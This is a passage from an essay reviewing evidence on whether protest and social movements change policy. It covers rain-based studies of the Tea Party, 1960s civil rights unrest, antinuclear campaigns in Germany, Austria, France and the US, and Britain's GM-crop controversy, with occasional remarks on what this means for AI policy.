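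Agnone's later work suggests another explanation. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) separated the stage at which Congress takes up an issue from the stage at which it passes a law. In their draft, the environmental movement directly affected the first stage but not the second. In the published version, *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (2010), the growth of national organizations mattered more than any other movement activity. Research on what Congress discusses will therefore tend to find movement influence that research on what it enacts may not.

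### What rain can show

None of these studies can fully separate protest from the mood that produces it. People march when they are angry, and angry people also vote and write to their representatives. Researchers cannot assign protests to places at random, but the weather sometimes comes close to doing so, which makes it a natural experiment.

The Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing income tax. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used the rain that fell on some of the rallies to measure their effects.

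Suppose 200 counties with similar politics and the same chance of rain each hold a rally on the same day in mid-April 2009. An average of 1,000 people attend in the dry counties and 600 in the wet ones. In the November 2010 congressional elections, Republicans get 2,800 more votes in the average dry county than in the average wet one. Rain can't directly change how someone votes nineteen months later. If it affected the vote only by keeping people away from the rallies, the 400 extra protesters account for the 2,800 extra votes, or seven votes each.

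The Harvard Crimson (2013) reported 440,000 to 810,000 protesters at the Tea Party rallies and 3.2 to 5.8 million additional Republican votes, or about seven votes per protester. An earlier draft of the study, quoted in The American Prospect, put the figure at seven to fourteen. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies changed people's views and didn't just reveal existing ones.

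The estimate of seven votes per marcher includes everything the rally led to, such as new local groups and later meetings, so it doesn't mean that each marcher persuaded seven neighbors. Good weather on the first day left a stronger local movement, which had a year and a half to work before the election.

The method could mislead if rain affected the election other than through the rallies, or if it did not fall more or less at random among comparable places. Because rain covers whole regions at once, hundreds of counties also provide far fewer than hundreds of independent comparisons. And the Tea Party had an advantage that few movements start with, because one of the two major parties was out of power and eager to adopt its demands.

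### Violence and disruption

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the 1960s affected news coverage, speeches in Congress, public opinion and votes. He found that nonviolent and violent protests drew different kinds of attention. When police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers wrote about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, coverage and political speech turned to crime and social control.

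The Democratic presidential vote rose 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests, according to PoliSciData's summary of Wasow's results. Violent protest in 1968 probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, and may have decided that year's presidential election for Richard Nixon. Wasow also used rainfall in the days after Martin Luther King's assassination to separate the effect of the unrest from the characteristics of the cities where it broke out.

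At the lower end of that second range, the claim about the election becomes doubtful. The result also may not apply to other periods. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Daniela Blei that the 1960s riots were far more destructive than anything recent and took place near the peak of racial tension in the twentieth-century United States.

In spring 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked oil terminals. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, commissioned YouGov to survey about 2,000 people before, during and near the end of the campaign. The nonprofit reported the results in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support for climate policies*. The Climate Emergency Fund cites polling on Just Stop Oil that shows a small rise in support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when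 a disruptive group makes a moderate one look reasonable, but the rise was small enough that other news could have caused it.

Victoria University of Wellington's *The benefits of climate protest* (2025) reports very little evidence that protest backfires, as does a review of 50 recent studies by researchers at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, described by WhoWhatWhy. The evidence on whether protest lowers emissions is much thinner. Grist mentions one suggestive finding, that places with less protest on the first Earth Day had dirtier air twenty years later. Most of the literature measures headlines and opinions, and its conclusion about backfire covers tactics such as blocking roads and throwing soup at the glass over paintings. Wasow's result is the better guide to protests in which people are injured or buildings are burned.

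### Fourteen recent protest waves

Most of the evidence above comes from movements that researchers hand-picked. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* avoids much of this selection bias by starting from a database of nearly all American protests between 2017 and 2022 and identifying 14 waves of protest on subjects such as gun control, immigration, racial justice and the environment. It tracks Twitter posts, Google searches, surveys, election results and politicians' behavior before and after each wave began, and compares places with a lot of protest to places with little.

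*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, another version, reports that fourteen waves of protest produced a great deal of internet activity but, with one exception, no detectable change in opinion or voting. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protest after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which shifted views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats. One wave in fourteen is about the closest this literature comes to a rate for how often protest changes minds. That rate covers fairly quick effects in a polarized country, and would miss a movement whose influence took ten years.

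The Tea Party result is hard to reconcile with this. The Tea Party may have been one of the exceptions, or it may have mattered because its rallies led to local groups, while many recent marches produced no lasting organization.

Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* falls between the two. It finds moderate evidence that protest has fairly small effects on opinion and voting, and mixed evidence that it affects policy. *Do Protests Work*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, is stricter about method. It set aside two of five studies on protest and voting because they were observational and had no natural experiment.

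### Conditions that recur

Giugni and Agnone both found that favorable public opinion helps protest change policy, but opinion alone is often not enough. In the data Gilens and Page used, changes that 80 percent of the public favored became policy only about 43 percent of the time. So the fact that 91 percent of Americans want guardrails on AI is weaker evidence of a coming law than it looks, particularly since "guardrails" can mean many different rules.

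Of the conditions that help movements change policy, having allies inside government has the broadest support in the research, but the most enthusiastic allies aren't always the most useful. In *Friends or Foes*, environmental bills did better when their sponsors had voting records near the middle of Congress than when the sponsors were far from it. This would favor a movement whose issue isn't yet tied to one party, which seems to be true of AI for now. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI, unlike many earlier technological disruptions, has not become strongly polarizing.

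Movements also seem to do better when the matter is still undecided, though no study here tests this directly. The best indirect evidence is in the Gilens and Page data. Where interest groups took sides, most of them opposed the change in 55 percent of cases. Even proposals with strong support from both interest groups and the affluent passed only about 56 percent of the time. American government makes it much easier to stop something than to start it. This bias can help a campaign to keep a new facility out of a county, but a campaign for a federal licensing law has to overcome it because developers are already free to build.

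The evidence that lasting organization helps movements change policy is suggestive. It includes the Tea Party's local groups and the national environmental organizations. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* also reports that cities with large, sustained and well-organized Black Lives Matter protests adopted more police reforms, such as limits on the use of force and civilian oversight. But those cities may have been readier for reform to begin with. Giugni found that growth in the membership of movement organizations led politicians to make more supportive statements but did not change policy.

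Under all these conditions, policy might have changed without any movement, because the public already agreed and powerful politicians were willing. In Giugni's American data, the share of Democratic seats in Congress predicted environmental spending even when protest was left out of the equation. The joint effect fits the view that movements speed up or enlarge changes that were already possible much better than the view that they force unwilling governments to act.

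### How much of this concerns technology?

Very little of the evidence on protest and policy concerns campaigns against a particular technology. Among the statistical studies, only Giugni's antinuclear data do, and the US data consist of about 16 yearly observations. The US nuclear industry was also close to collapse after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so it is hard to measure how much the protesters contributed. Herbert Kitschelt's in-depth comparison of antinuclear movements in four countries is a better guide, but it doesn't estimate how often protest changes policy. Agnone's subject, environmental law, is related because those laws regulate industrial technology.

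These researchers measured votes, budgets and laws, which cover only part of the AI question. They didn't measure whether a company delayed a product or changed its testing, although companies make the first decisions about frontier AI. None of the data sets include citizens' assemblies either, so they can't show whether a movement does better than an assembly would have done on the same issue.

A search found no experiment on how protests about AI affect public opinion, so an organizer deciding whether to block the entrance of an AI company's office has to extrapolate from other protests, such as those at British oil terminals. The nearest evidence about AI is a test of messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which 1,063 respondents reacted to different descriptions of AI risk. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and warnings about human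 extinction did worst in every demographic group. Social Change Lab argues, in a report quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that social movements may suit AI particularly well because the technology moves fast and unpredictably. This argument is reasonable but untested.

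## Did the anti-nuclear movement stop nuclear power?

Organized opposition to nuclear power arose in nearly every rich democracy in the 1970s, but the results varied widely. Austria finished a plant and never switched it on, while France built dozens and eventually got about 70 percent of its electricity from them. Activists in these countries copied one another's tactics and made much the same arguments, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with the countries than with the movements.

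### Similar movements, different states

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It traced their different outcomes to two features of the state. The first is how open the state is to outsiders, for example through regional governments, a strong legislature and several competing parties. The second is how well it can carry out its plans, which depends on centralized government, control over the electricity industry and courts that don't interfere. Opponents tended to lobby, testify and sue in more open states, and were more likely to occupy building sites where the state shut them out.

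| Country | Open to challengers? | Able to carry out its plans? | Average plant delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | No | 86 months |
| West Germany | No | No | 56 months |
| France | No | Yes | 16 months |

The delays closely match the third column. Sweden's openness showed in a 1980 referendum rather than in delays. About 40 percent of voters chose the fastest phase-out on offer, but the government won with a promise to phase out nuclear power much later.

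With four countries and four combinations, each combination has only one example, so almost any other difference between the countries, such as France's having little coal or oil, would fit the results as well. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, objects that Kitschelt mixed up lasting institutions with who happened to hold power, and he classes West Germany, with its federal system and strong courts, as fairly open. Kitschelt's account also has a factual problem, because Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found that French opponents went to court about as much as German and American ones. Hilson, in *Critiquing Kitschelt*, argues that this finding defeats the whole framework, because the framework was supposed to explain why activists in different countries chose different tactics.

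Kriesi keeps the part of the theory that holds that states that struggle to carry out their plans give movements many chances to block something, but can seldom deliver a new policy that a movement asks for. This matters here because antinuclear campaigners mostly wanted to block something.

Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, widened the comparison to 18 countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He calculated the share of each country's intended reactors that never ran. The strength of the movement made no statistically significant difference. Splits among leading politicians mattered most, followed by hostile public opinion. Movements did especially well in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where no plant yet existed and no one had invested billions in one. The open institutions that Kitschelt stressed mattered only when Kolb excluded those four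 countries.

Kolb's measure overstates the movement's effect, though, since it counts a planned reactor as prevented even if the utility dropped it because it no longer needed the power. Kolb also wrote from the Bewegungsstiftung, a German foundation that funds social movements. Neither point undermines his finding about movement strength, which a sympathizer would not have wanted.

### Wyhl and the courts

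In the early 1970s, West German planners expected electricity demand to grow by 7 percent a year, enough to triple it by 1990, and planned eight new nuclear plants to meet it, according to Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*. One was planned for Wyhl, a village in the wine country of the upper Rhine. On February 18, 1975, some 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and vintners, walked onto the cleared site and got every machine shut down within an hour, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Anti-nuclear protest, Wyhl, Germany, 1975*. Police evicted them, but several thousand people returned a few days later and the camp stayed for most of the year.

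In Germany a lawsuit against a building permit stops the work unless the licensing authority declares that construction can't wait. The authority had done so for the planned reactor at Wyhl, arguing that the region would otherwise run short of electricity. The administrative court in Freiburg didn't believe this and overturned the declaration in March 1975. Two years later it banned construction, citing faults in the design rather than the protest. An appeals court overturned the ban in 1982, so the utility had won in court. By then forecasts of electricity demand had fallen sharply, and the state government let the project lapse.

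The occupation kept the builders off the site until the courts acted, and the courts delayed the project until the region no longer needed the plant, so no single step stopped it.

In 1977 courts suspended work at four more plants elsewhere in West Germany. In the case over Brokdorf, near Hamburg, the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted one another, which supports Kolb's point about divided elites. Officials began to demand proof that a plant's waste could be stored or disposed of, and they issued no construction licenses between July 1977 and July 1982. According to Kitschelt, no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a license by the time he wrote. Kolb names one German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, that litigation eventually closed for good.

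French opponents also sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and lost almost everywhere. France had no nuclear energy law that spelled out safety standards, so its courts could review little beyond procedure. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The march ended in a violent battle with the police, the movement never fully recovered, and the government changed nothing. Both major French political camps supported nuclear power. The Socialists had some sympathy for the protesters but argued mainly about who should own the industry.

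### Austria's finished plant

Austria's government began building a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, in 1972. Early opposition was local and came largely from conservative and far-right nature groups. Students, including Maoists, joined from about 1975. In 1976 the government tried to calm the dispute by sending experts from both sides to debate in ten cities. Opponents packed the halls, and at a Vienna meeting of about 1,000 people, nine in ten were against nuclear power and discussion was impossible. The tour also brought together scattered local groups, which formed a national organization. This account comes from Christian Forstner's chapter in Kirchhof (2020), *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*.

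Austria's main opposition party, the People's Party, had always favored nuclear power, but in 1977 it withdrew its support for the Zwentendorf plant, according to House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, then called a referendum and promised to resign if he lost. On November 5, 1978, 1,606,308 people voted against opening the plant and 1,576,839 voted for it, according to Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *The Year 1978*. If 15,000 of those who voted against it had voted for it instead, the plant would have opened.

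The margin was so small that each of several causes was enough to tip the result. Some conservatives who supported nuclear power probably voted No to get rid of Kreisky. Only 64 percent of voters turned out, compared with more than 90 percent at parliamentary elections, which suggests that many Social Democrats stayed home. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, where up to 20,000 people had marched against a planned Swiss reactor just over the border, 84 percent voted No. Kolb calls the result a kind of accident, which seems right about the margin, but without the movement there would have been no referendum and the plant would have started up quietly.

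Kreisky didn't resign. A month later parliament unanimously banned nuclear power, and in 1979 he won another election.

### American licensing

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act allowed anyone whose interests a reactor might affect to ask for a hearing, once before construction and again before operation. These "intervenors" could question the utility's witnesses and appeal, but they hardly ever won outright. Opponents did better with a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental damage for itself. The commission stopped licensing for about 18 months while it rewrote its rules, which also held up reactors that nobody had sued over.

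In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of two planned reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire. One of the reactors opened in 1990, after the main owner had gone bankrupt. At Shoreham, on Long Island, opponents won a complete victory through the county government. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required an evacuation plan for the area around each plant. Suffolk County studied its roads, concluded in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The utility had spent more than $5 billion on the finished plant, and in 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar.

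Massachusetts tried the same refusal against Seabrook, close to its border. In 1987 regulators changed the rule so that a utility could write the plan itself, and Seabrook got its license. Shoreham's opponents had a governor on their side and a veto point that an accident had created and regulators weakened a few years later.

### Germany's exit and the Ethics Commission

The West German movement helped found the Green Party, which entered the federal government with the Social Democrats in 1998. In 2000 that government negotiated a nuclear exit with the utilities. The resulting law, passed in 2002, banned new plants and gave each existing one a quota of electricity equal to about 32 years of operation, so the last would close in the early 2020s. In 2010 Angela Merkel's center-right government extended those lifetimes by an average of 12 years, even though opponents had formed a human chain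 120 kilometers long that April.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension, and she soon took the seven oldest reactors offline for three months. On March 26, by the organizers' count, 250,000 people marched in four German cities. The next day Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, after 58 years in power there, and a Green became premier.

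Merkel had meanwhile appointed an Ethics Commission of 17 people, chaired by a former environment minister and the head of the main research funding agency. It included scientists, two bishops, a chemical company's chief executive and the leader of the mining, chemical and energy workers' union, but nobody from the nuclear utilities or the antinuclear groups. The government chose the members for their standing, whereas South Korea in 2017 drew a citizens' panel by lot to consider two half-built reactors. After eight weeks the commission recommended ending nuclear power within ten years. On June 30 the Bundestag agreed by 513 votes to 79.

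The oldest reactors were already offline when the Ethics Commission first met, so it did not cause their closure. It considered what risk a society should accept, rather than reporting a technical finding that the plants were unsafe. The government's engineering advisers, the Reactor Safety Commission, reported in May that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. The Ethics Commission described one view that a disaster with no clear limits in space or time can't be weighed against benefits at all, and another that nuclear power has to be compared with the alternatives. It argued that both led to an exit, because Germany could replace its reactors with less risky sources.

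This probably helped most with the Christian Democrats. They had voted for longer lifetimes only eight months earlier, and the commission gave them a reason other than fear of the voters to reverse themselves. The support of bishops, industry and a union also made the law harder to attack. But an exit law would very likely have passed without the commission, perhaps by a smaller margin. The exit is harder to explain without the movement. The 2011 timetable largely restored that of 2002, which the Greens had won in government, while Britain and France kept their nuclear programs after the same disaster in Japan.

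### Costs, demand and accidents

A strong rival explanation is that nuclear power became too expensive to compete. American utilities canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973, and many of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand slowed from about 7 percent a year to between 2 and 3 percent after the oil crisis. Even France trimmed its program slightly in 1981 because it expected excess capacity.

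Kolb replies that politics shaped the economics. A plant that gets its permits quickly is already running when the forecast collapses, but one held up in court has barely been started and is easy to cancel. Delay also costs money directly. A utility that borrows $1 billion at 10 percent interest and waits five years to sell any power owes $1.61 billion for the same plant. Kolb cites a 1981 West German estimate that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements. He also cites research by the American energy analyst Charles Komanoff, which found that the stricter standards of the 1970s doubled the materials and labor needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work.

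Protest didn't cause all of that. Regulators also learned from accidents, such as the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labor. Delays and changing rules may explain some of this, but some looks like poor management. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that construction costs per kilowatt had also risen in France, where protesters delayed very little. Later official figures showed a smaller rise.

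No study isolates how much protest contributed to stopping nuclear power, and the evidence doesn't support a percentage. In the United States, slower demand and higher costs would probably have ended the ordering boom on their own. Protest made some plants more expensive and helped end a few, such as Shoreham. It mattered more in West Germany, because officials stopped issuing construction licenses for five years while the government still wanted more reactors. It mattered most in Denmark, where the ruling Social Democrats favored nuclear power but dropped it from their energy program in 1976 after seeing polls that showed strong opposition.

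The Danish decision also came before any famous accident, as did Austria's referendum and the occupation of Wyhl. So accidents can't explain the early victories, though they may explain later ones. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, tested the effect of accidents by comparing newspaper reports of protest in four countries before and after Chernobyl. Protest surged in Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland, and barely changed in France or the Netherlands. The amount of radiation doesn't explain the difference. At a bridge over the Rhine, German authorities kept children off the grass, while French officials on the other side declared lettuces much like the German ones harmless. German activists were already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and had brought 80,000 people there less than a month before the accident.

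In the Netherlands, by contrast, the government postponed a decision on new reactors just after Chernobyl, with an election coming, although the few rallies that followed drew only a few dozen people. An accident can therefore change policy with almost no protest, at least where politicians already fear the voters. Chernobyl also led directly to Italy's 1987 vote against nuclear power.

### What winning cost

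Austria spent 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, on a plant that never produced electricity, and its utilities later built a coal- and gas-fired station a few kilometers away. Germany's nuclear exit cost far more. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data on power plants to estimate how the system would have run if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output, and it estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

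In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from some 1,100 additional deaths annually. This implies a value of roughly $7.6 million per life, and the dollar figure depends heavily on that choice, though the estimate of deaths does not. They also estimated what Germany saved through lower accident risk and less nuclear waste, and even their largest estimates were far below $12 billion.

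The movement answers that such calculations leave out the particular risks of nuclear power. No one can fully insure against an accident that forces a whole region to evacuate, and estimates of its probability rest on very few cases. Waste remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and Germany still has no permanent place to put it. Opponents can also say that reactors didn't cause the pollution, and that governments chose to close them before the coal plants.

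A rough calculation shows how expensive a nuclear accident would have to be to justify closing reactors. Suppose closing ten reactors costs €5 billion a year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) and had produced two accidents with enormous radioactive releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 7,000 reactor-years. At that rate ten reactors would have one such accident every 700 years, and it would have to cost about €3.5 trillion, more than Germany's entire economic output in 2011, for the closures to break even. German plants were probably safer than average, which would raise the figure. Someone who thinks certain disasters are unacceptable at any probability can reject this calculation, as part of the Ethics Commission did, but then has to explain why a steady toll of deaths from coal is acceptable.

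The waste argument is a weaker case for closing the reactors early, since Germany needs a repository for decades of existing waste either way. The point about coal is a fair criticism of governments, but the movement pressed for the reactors to close first, and it succeeded. Based on the evidence about air pollution, the early closures probably killed more people than they saved.

### How long the victories last

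Governments are now reversing the movement's legal victories. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 law phasing out nuclear power, and Denmark's government said it would study modern reactors, forty years after parliament ruled out nuclear power. That August the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants. In October Italy's cabinet approved a bill to bring nuclear power back, although Italians had voted against it twice, most recently in 2011, by 94 percent. Sweden, which promised in 1980 to phase out its reactors, now subsidizes new ones. Higher energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and concern about the climate have weakened the coalitions that once opposed nuclear power.

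The movement's victories are harder to reverse where it closed reactors or prevented their construction. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but demolition was already under way, and an operator can't restart a plant whose cooling towers are gone. New reactors would need a site, a builder and many billions of euros, and would face the same courts and local opponents. Kolb found that movements won most easily where no reactor yet existed, and Germany's position is now closer to Denmark's in 1976. Austria's ban survived the Social Democratic government's attempt to undo it in 1985, and parliament wrote it into the constitution in 1999.

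## Who decided the fate of genetically modified crops in Europe?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted DNA from another organism, usually so that it can survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat it. American farmers have grown them on a large scale since 1996. British farmers have never grown one commercially, and the rest of Europe grows very little. Britain comes closest to allowing a direct comparison of the three routes to influence, because lay panels, a protest campaign and several expert bodies all took up the question of GM crops there between 1994 and 2004.

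### The panel of 1994

In November 1994, sixteen members of the public spent three days in London questioning scientists, company representatives and campaigners about plant biotechnology. This was Britain's first consensus conference, a Danish format in which a small lay panel hears experts and writes a report that all its members can accept. The Science Museum ran it, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public funder of research, paid for it. In Denmark, parliament had agreed with one panel's advice against public funding for genetic modification, according to Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*.

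The organizers advertised in regional newspapers and got more than 400 applicants. The Independent reported that they picked 16 at random, while the Open University describes a steering committee that chose a cross-section by age, education and place of residence. Either way, everyone had volunteered, so the panel only loosely resembled a citizens' assembly. Its members prepared over two weekends and chose seven questions. *A bridge over muddled waters* (Times Higher Education, 1994) reported that they heard from witnesses including Ed Dart of Zeneca Seeds and Sue Mayer of Greenpeace, then wrote an eight-page summary without outside help.

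The panel's concerns included patents, labeling and the effects on poor countries. It made several recommendations, none of them radical, because all the members had to agree. The head of the BBSRC said the council would consider the findings when it discussed funding. John Durant of the Science Museum later judged that the conference had negligible influence on policy.

No minister had promised to respond, and the government had no pressing decision to make about GM crops. The public wasn't paying attention either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that examines the ethics of new science, set up a working party on GM crops in January 1998, and even then its members saw almost no press interest.

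Experts without public pressure behind them did no better. In 1995, social scientists in a publicly funded research program warned that the government would soon run into serious trouble over GM food, according to a briefing hosted by the STEPS Centre. The trouble came nearly four years later. In the briefing's account, successive governments ignored such research almost willfully.

### Why the supermarkets gave way

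The first GM foods in British stores met little opposition. In 1996 two chains began selling a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and clearly labeled. The same year, American soybeans started to arrive with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Soy goes into a large share of processed foods, so shoppers who didn't want GM food could no longer easily avoid it.

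Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace campaigned against the supermarkets, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food". In March 1998 Iceland, a frozen-food chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By spring 1999 the other big chains and manufacturers such as Unilever were doing the same. Durant, quoted in Nutraceuticals World's *Eurotrends* (2000), thought that industry and government had drifted "out of touch" with public concerns, and that Britain's campaigning newspapers were bound to exploit this.

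A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, and each put its own name on thousands of products, so a scandal over one ingredient could damage a chain's whole range. Suppose a chain has a million customers who each spend £50 a week, and it keeps 5 percent as profit, or £130 per customer per year. Using GM soy saves the chain £1 million a year, but if the controversy drives away 2 percent of its customers, it loses £2.6 million. Dropping GM soy is then more profitable, even if the directors think it is safe and 98 percent of customers don't care. Once one chain has dropped it, worried shoppers can switch to that chain, which gives the others more reason to follow.

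The campaign therefore needed only enough shoppers who might plausibly go elsewhere, not a majority or a law. Changing stores takes a shopper little effort, so the free-rider problem that Olson described was much milder than usual. Food companies stopped buying GM crops, so British farmers had little reason to grow them for food. The market had mostly closed about five years before the government decided whether anyone could grow GM crops.

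This pressure worked only on ingredients that shoppers knew about. Europe went on importing millions of tons of soy a year, most of it GM, to feed livestock, and EU law has never required a label on meat, milk or eggs from those animals.

Other activists destroyed crops in field trials. In July 1999, Peter Melchett, the director of Greenpeace UK, and 27 others cut down part of a GM maize trial in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage the next year. Many raids were secret because the activists wanted to make experiments expensive rather than attract publicity. Guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although companies would probably have cut back anyway once they had lost their market.

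Expert bodies defended the products, with little effect on sales. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genetically modified crops* (May 1999) concluded that all GM food on sale in Britain was safe to eat and that the evidence didn't justify a moratorium on research, field trials or limited planting. According to edie's *UK government announces new biotech measures*, an official report found no evidence that the GM technologies used in food were inherently harmful, and the government accepted all its recommendations. The supermarkets didn't change their minds, and that November the seed industry agreed with ministers not to grow GM crops commercially until a series of large field trials had finished.

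The Nuffield working party got part of what it wanted. It had called for an independent committee to consider scientific and ethical issues together with public values, and in 2000 the government set up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which included critics of GM crops as well as scientists. The commission then proposed a national public debate.

### The trials, the reviews and the public debate

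The trials, called the farm-scale evaluations, tested whether GM crops harmed wildlife. The crops tolerated a powerful weedkiller, and researchers feared that farmers who used it would kill the weeds that insects and birds depend on. On roughly 200 farms, researchers had half a field sown with a GM variety and half with an ordinary one, then counted the weeds, seeds and insects in each half. They published the main results in October 2003. GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, and GM maize was better. The maize result had a weakness because many of the farmers had used atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban, on their ordinary maize.

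Two other official studies appeared in the summer of 2003. A panel under the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, found that the GM foods then on sale posed a very low risk to health and recommended judging each crop separately. The Cabinet Office's economists had to take the campaign into account, and they expected little benefit from GM crops in the short term, largely because shoppers didn't want them.

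The public debate, GM Nation?, took place in the same summer. It began with six regional meetings, and people around the country held between 400 and 700 more. Participants sent in about 37,000 feedback forms, and just over half of the participants wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Only 2 percent would be happy to eat GM food, according to a press report in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*.

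These people had chosen to take part, and many already had strong opinions. To check how typical they were, the organizers also convened ten small groups that left out anyone deeply involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. The groups also opposed early planting, but wanted delay rather than a ban. The Open University reports that as they learned more, they became more convinced of the medical benefits of genetic modification and more worried about its long-term effects on health.

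Independent evaluators then ran a survey, which found that 36 percent of respondents opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent were undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation, said that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested, although the survey confirmed widespread concern. The survey also found that 79 percent wanted organizations separate from government to regulate GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

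Two citizens' juries, in Newcastle and St Albans, heard expert witnesses and favored keeping the moratorium on commercial planting, according to *GM moratorium ‘should continue’*. The juries had 30 members in all. Both Greenpeace and Unilever helped fund them.

The GM Nation? public debate had a budget of £500,000, which its organizers had fought to double. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until 2003, later said in an Open University recording that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". According to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*, Margaret Beckett, the secretary of state responsible, promised to reflect on the debate together with the science review and the study of costs, but she did not promise to follow the debate's conclusions.

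### The decision of 2004

On March 9, 2004, Beckett announced that the government saw no scientific case for a blanket ban. It would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape but allow one variety of GM maize, on conditions meant to keep the wildlife benefits seen in the trials. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic. Nobody has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since.

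The 2004 decision matched the trial results crop by crop, but not the public debate, in which most participants wanted no planting, at least for the time being. Ministers therefore visibly followed the experts, though on a narrow question that the experts would probably never have studied on such a scale without the protests. The trials took years, and the industry had agreed not to plant until they were over. Without the campaign, ministers would probably have let farmers plant in about 1999.

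Responsibility for Bayer's withdrawal is harder to assign. Bayer blamed the government's conditions, and its maize was for cattle feed, where supermarkets had applied the least pressure. But Bayer would have had more reason to accept conditions on its first product if it had expected the European market for GM seed to grow.

### The European moratorium and the trade dispute

Britain couldn't have settled the matter for Europe, because under the EU rules of the 1990s a company applied for approval in one country, and if other governments objected, national ministers voted. In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize although most governments had refused to back it. Austria and Luxembourg soon banned the maize at home. These bans came a year before the supermarket Iceland's announcement, so politics mattered more than shopping in those two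 countries.

In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM ingredients. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the council of ministers, and 26 were enough to block a proposal. The EU never passed a moratorium, but it approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. France joined the blockade even though, a year earlier, a panel of 14 French citizens had rejected a moratorium and asked instead for close regulation, with more say for non-experts (BioCentury, *French referees issue split decision*, 1998).

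The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. By then the EU had adopted its labeling rules and resumed some approvals, mostly for imports, so the ruling changed little. When the Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans, other EU governments outvoted it.

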